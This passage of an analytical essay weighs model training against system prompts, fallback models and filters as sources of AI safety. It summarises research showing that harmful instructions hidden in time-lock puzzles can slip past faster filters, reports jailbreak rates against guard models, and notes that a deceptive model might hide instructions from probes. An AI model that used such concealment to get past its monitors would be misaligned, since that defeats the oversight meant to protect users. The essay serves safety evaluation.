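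A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Llama's internal states could clearly separate the bully's request from the bereaved man's even if its training gave it no strong tendency to refuse the bully. In that case, the probe uses information that is in the model but doesn't lead it to refuse. The block therefore suggests that the information needed for good judgment is there, but it isn't evidence that training gave the model good judgment.

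A new model could also make probes more accurate by representing harm more clearly, even if the probes' design stays the same. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train the same kind of probe on the old and new models with the same data.

### System prompts depend on the model following them

Safe behaviour that appears only with a system prompt also fails the removal test. One example is the large drop in Claude Fable 5.1's harmful replies on claude.ai. But a system prompt is only text, and it works because the model's weights make it tend to follow such instructions.

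A small student experiment gives a rough idea of how far instructions can replace safety training. It compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model with little safety training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, a similar model with much more. Each model was tested without a system prompt and with every combination of three prompts: one with a few sentences, one with eight principles and one with thirty rules.

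With suitable prompts, the DeepSeek model refused harmful requests almost as often as RealSafe, within about 5%. It refused about half as many of the most misleading harmless requests as RealSafe did, and a fifth to a tenth as many of the other borderline ones. Telling the model to be safe wasn't enough to balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The shortest prompt, used on its own, made it refuse noticeably more harmless requests.

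The experiment shows that a model with little safety training can still follow safety instructions well. It doesn't show that instructions are better than safety training in general. RealSafe's training was unusually blunt, since the model refused 98% to 100% of the most misleading harmless requests. The two models also came from different base models, Qwen and Llama, which could explain some of the gap.

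Following instructions improves safety only when the instructions are good. *DecodingTrust* found that hostile system prompts made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce abuse. A model's tendency to obey whatever the system prompt contains is therefore a different disposition from its tendency to refuse abusive requests, and a model-only score measures only the second.

The first stage of GPT-5's training makes the model even harder to separate from its safeguards. OpenAI puts a safety policy in the prompt, then trains the model to behave as if the text were still there once it is removed. Caution that depends on the policy fails the removal test before this training and passes it afterwards, even though the policy's wording is the same.

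### A fallback brings in a second set of weights

When a system has a fallback model, we have to specify which model we are testing before we apply the removal test. When a classifier passes a request from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8's dispositions determine the reply. Removing the fallback would remove that reply, so it is evidence about the training of Opus 4.8, an older model, and not about Fable 5.1.

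The same is true when the fallback improves the reply, as when a company sends messages about suicide to a model it has trained to handle them with special care. The default model, whose name may be on the product, contributes nothing to the answer. Part of the improvement comes from the second model's training, which testers can measure by sending that model the same messages directly.

### The argument that outside filters can't be enough

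All four cases depend on judgment that some model learned. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, make a stronger claim: a filter outside the model can't supply the judgment that the model lacks. Their result for input filters has four main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it guards.
- The filter's makers can try prompts on the model while training the filter, but the filter can't use the model's weights when it runs.
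- The filter has to let ordinary prompts through, and these vary a great deal.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a way to lock a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long computation that extra computers can't speed up. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time:

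solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The sender makes *n* by multiplying two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and knowing them gives her a shortcut. She computes e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then r^e mod n. If p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The sender gets e = 32 mod 20 = 12, and 2^12 mod 33 is also 4. With very large primes and a very large *t*, the shortcut saves nearly all the work.

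Ball and colleagues use a puzzle that takes time to solve to hide a harmful instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose has time to solve the puzzle, read the instruction and follow it. A much faster filter can't solve the puzzle or tell the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues' result for output filters covers even filters with more computing power than the model, but it also assumes that the harm in a reply is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Most people would immediately see the harm in a text urging a classmate to hurt herself, so this result doesn't apply to the bully's request.

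Ball and colleagues conclude from both results that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They also see a dilemma in building a stronger filter. A filter as capable as the model would have to be aligned too, and developers who could align it could use it in place of the model.

### What the theorem does not show

The proof builds a malicious model around an honest one, and no one sells such a model. It doesn't show that attackers can use this method on a model that a company has trained honestly. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) makes this limit explicit in its notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who co-authored the theorem.

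Ball and colleagues reasonably reply that an outside regulator who can't inspect a model has to allow for the possibility that it is malicious, so a filter the regulator can rely on must work for every model. This supports their call for auditors to have access to the weights. The argument is weaker for a company that trained the model itself and can study how it behaves.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, moves the claim about intelligence and judgment to an appendix and concludes instead that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". This goes further than the theorem, which shows that much faster filters can fail. As Marinov and Fitzgerald point out, the theorem doesn't rule out an equally powerful filter, but such a filter might also be open to attack. Matching the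 model's resources might therefore be unnecessary for most uses and insufficient for some.

Activation probes may avoid the problem that input filters have, because they use the model's internal states. If the model has to solve a puzzle before it can read a harmful instruction, a probe that runs after the model has solved it might detect the instruction without solving the puzzle itself. A model built to deceive might also hide the instruction from the probe, but the theorem about outside filters doesn't establish whether it could.

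### A floor under the harm rate

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend the argument to training. They assume that safety training makes harmful replies less likely but never impossible. In symbols, if a reply *y* to a prompt *x* had some chance before training, it still has some afterwards:

P(y | x) > 0 before training ⇒ P(y | x) > 0 after training

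Some researchers argue that if a filter can sample only a limited number of replies before choosing one, some harm will always get through. They call this remaining harm a harm floor.

This argument works only if the filter must pass on one of the model's replies, because a filter that replaced every reply with a refusal would have a harm rate of zero. The argument also doesn't establish how high the harm floor is. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so the floor could be one harmful reply in ten or one in a billion.

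Dutt and colleagues measured the floor by letting simple filters choose among increasing numbers of replies. The table shows the share of final replies they counted as harmful for one of these filters.

| Model | Up to 1 query | Up to 16 queries | Up to 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

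The rates level off, but these filters looked for keywords, and the harm labels also relied on keywords and phrases. Many of the remaining failures presented harmful details as education or analysis, which a keyword filter easily misses, so the rates might level off much lower with a better filter. They also may not have stopped falling, since the largest model's rate dropped by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries.

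Dutt and colleagues make an assumption under which neither training nor filters can guarantee a harm rate of zero, but they don't claim that alignment is impossible.

### How much an imperfect filter can contribute

We can only learn how much a filter contributes by measuring it. No filter catches everything, but that is true of a filter that misses one harmful prompt in a million as well as one that misses nearly all of them, so it doesn't show that filters contribute little.

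Filters differed widely in Ball and colleagues' own tests. They sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two small guard models, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. Each guard also checked the replies of models that answer harmful questions when unfiltered. About 34% of the prompts got past Llama Guard 2, and 79% got past ShieldGemma. Multiplying these figures by the share of replies that also passed, we find that 20% to 23% of the prompts got through both checks with Llama Guard 2, compared with 66% to 71% with ShieldGemma. Some of those replies may have been harmless, so the true failure rates could be lower.

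In an automated test, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while the first Llama Guard made almost no difference to a small Llama model. A filter can therefore contribute a lot or a little, and the theorem is consistent with both.

The theorem matters more for attackers who keep trying. If each attempt on a system had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may close the account first. Still, a filter that stops 95% of attempts may only delay a determined attacker, which isn't enough if a single success could cause a catastrophe. The same filter may be enough against the bully, who types a plain request and gives up when it fails.

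### Safety as a property of the system

One response to these mixed cases is to treat safety as a property of the whole product instead of dividing the credit between model and filters. The classmate is equally safe whether the model refuses to write the messages or a filter blocks them. Outside safeguards are also quicker to change than the model. Anthropic answered the Amazon researchers' technique with a new classifier within weeks, apparently without retraining Fable 5. Even Ball and colleagues write that complementary filters are necessary because models are difficult to align.

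The opposing view is that only the model's dispositions bear on whether alignment is succeeding, because alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. A filter that blocks a bad reply doesn't change the model. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 looked as safe as its predecessor, but without a system prompt it gave more harmful replies. Filters are also designed mainly to catch harms their makers expected, so they may miss things a model does without being asked, such as opening accounts under false names. As models take on work that people can't easily check, more of the possible harm will be hard to recognise, as Ball and colleagues' result for output filters assumes.

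The second view is right about what counts as evidence of alignment, but it gives filters too little weight, because many of them are trained models too. The success of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers shows that training can teach a model to recognise dangerous content, but not that it can teach a model to avoid producing it. Avoiding it is a different skill, and was less reliable in Anthropic's early experiments with jailbreaks.

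The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. Suppose a new model gives harmful replies to 20% of harmful prompts, up from 5% for the old one, while a better filter keeps the product's harm rate at 1%. The product is no more dangerous for its users, but a business that runs the new model without the filter will get four times as many harmful replies as it did with the old one.
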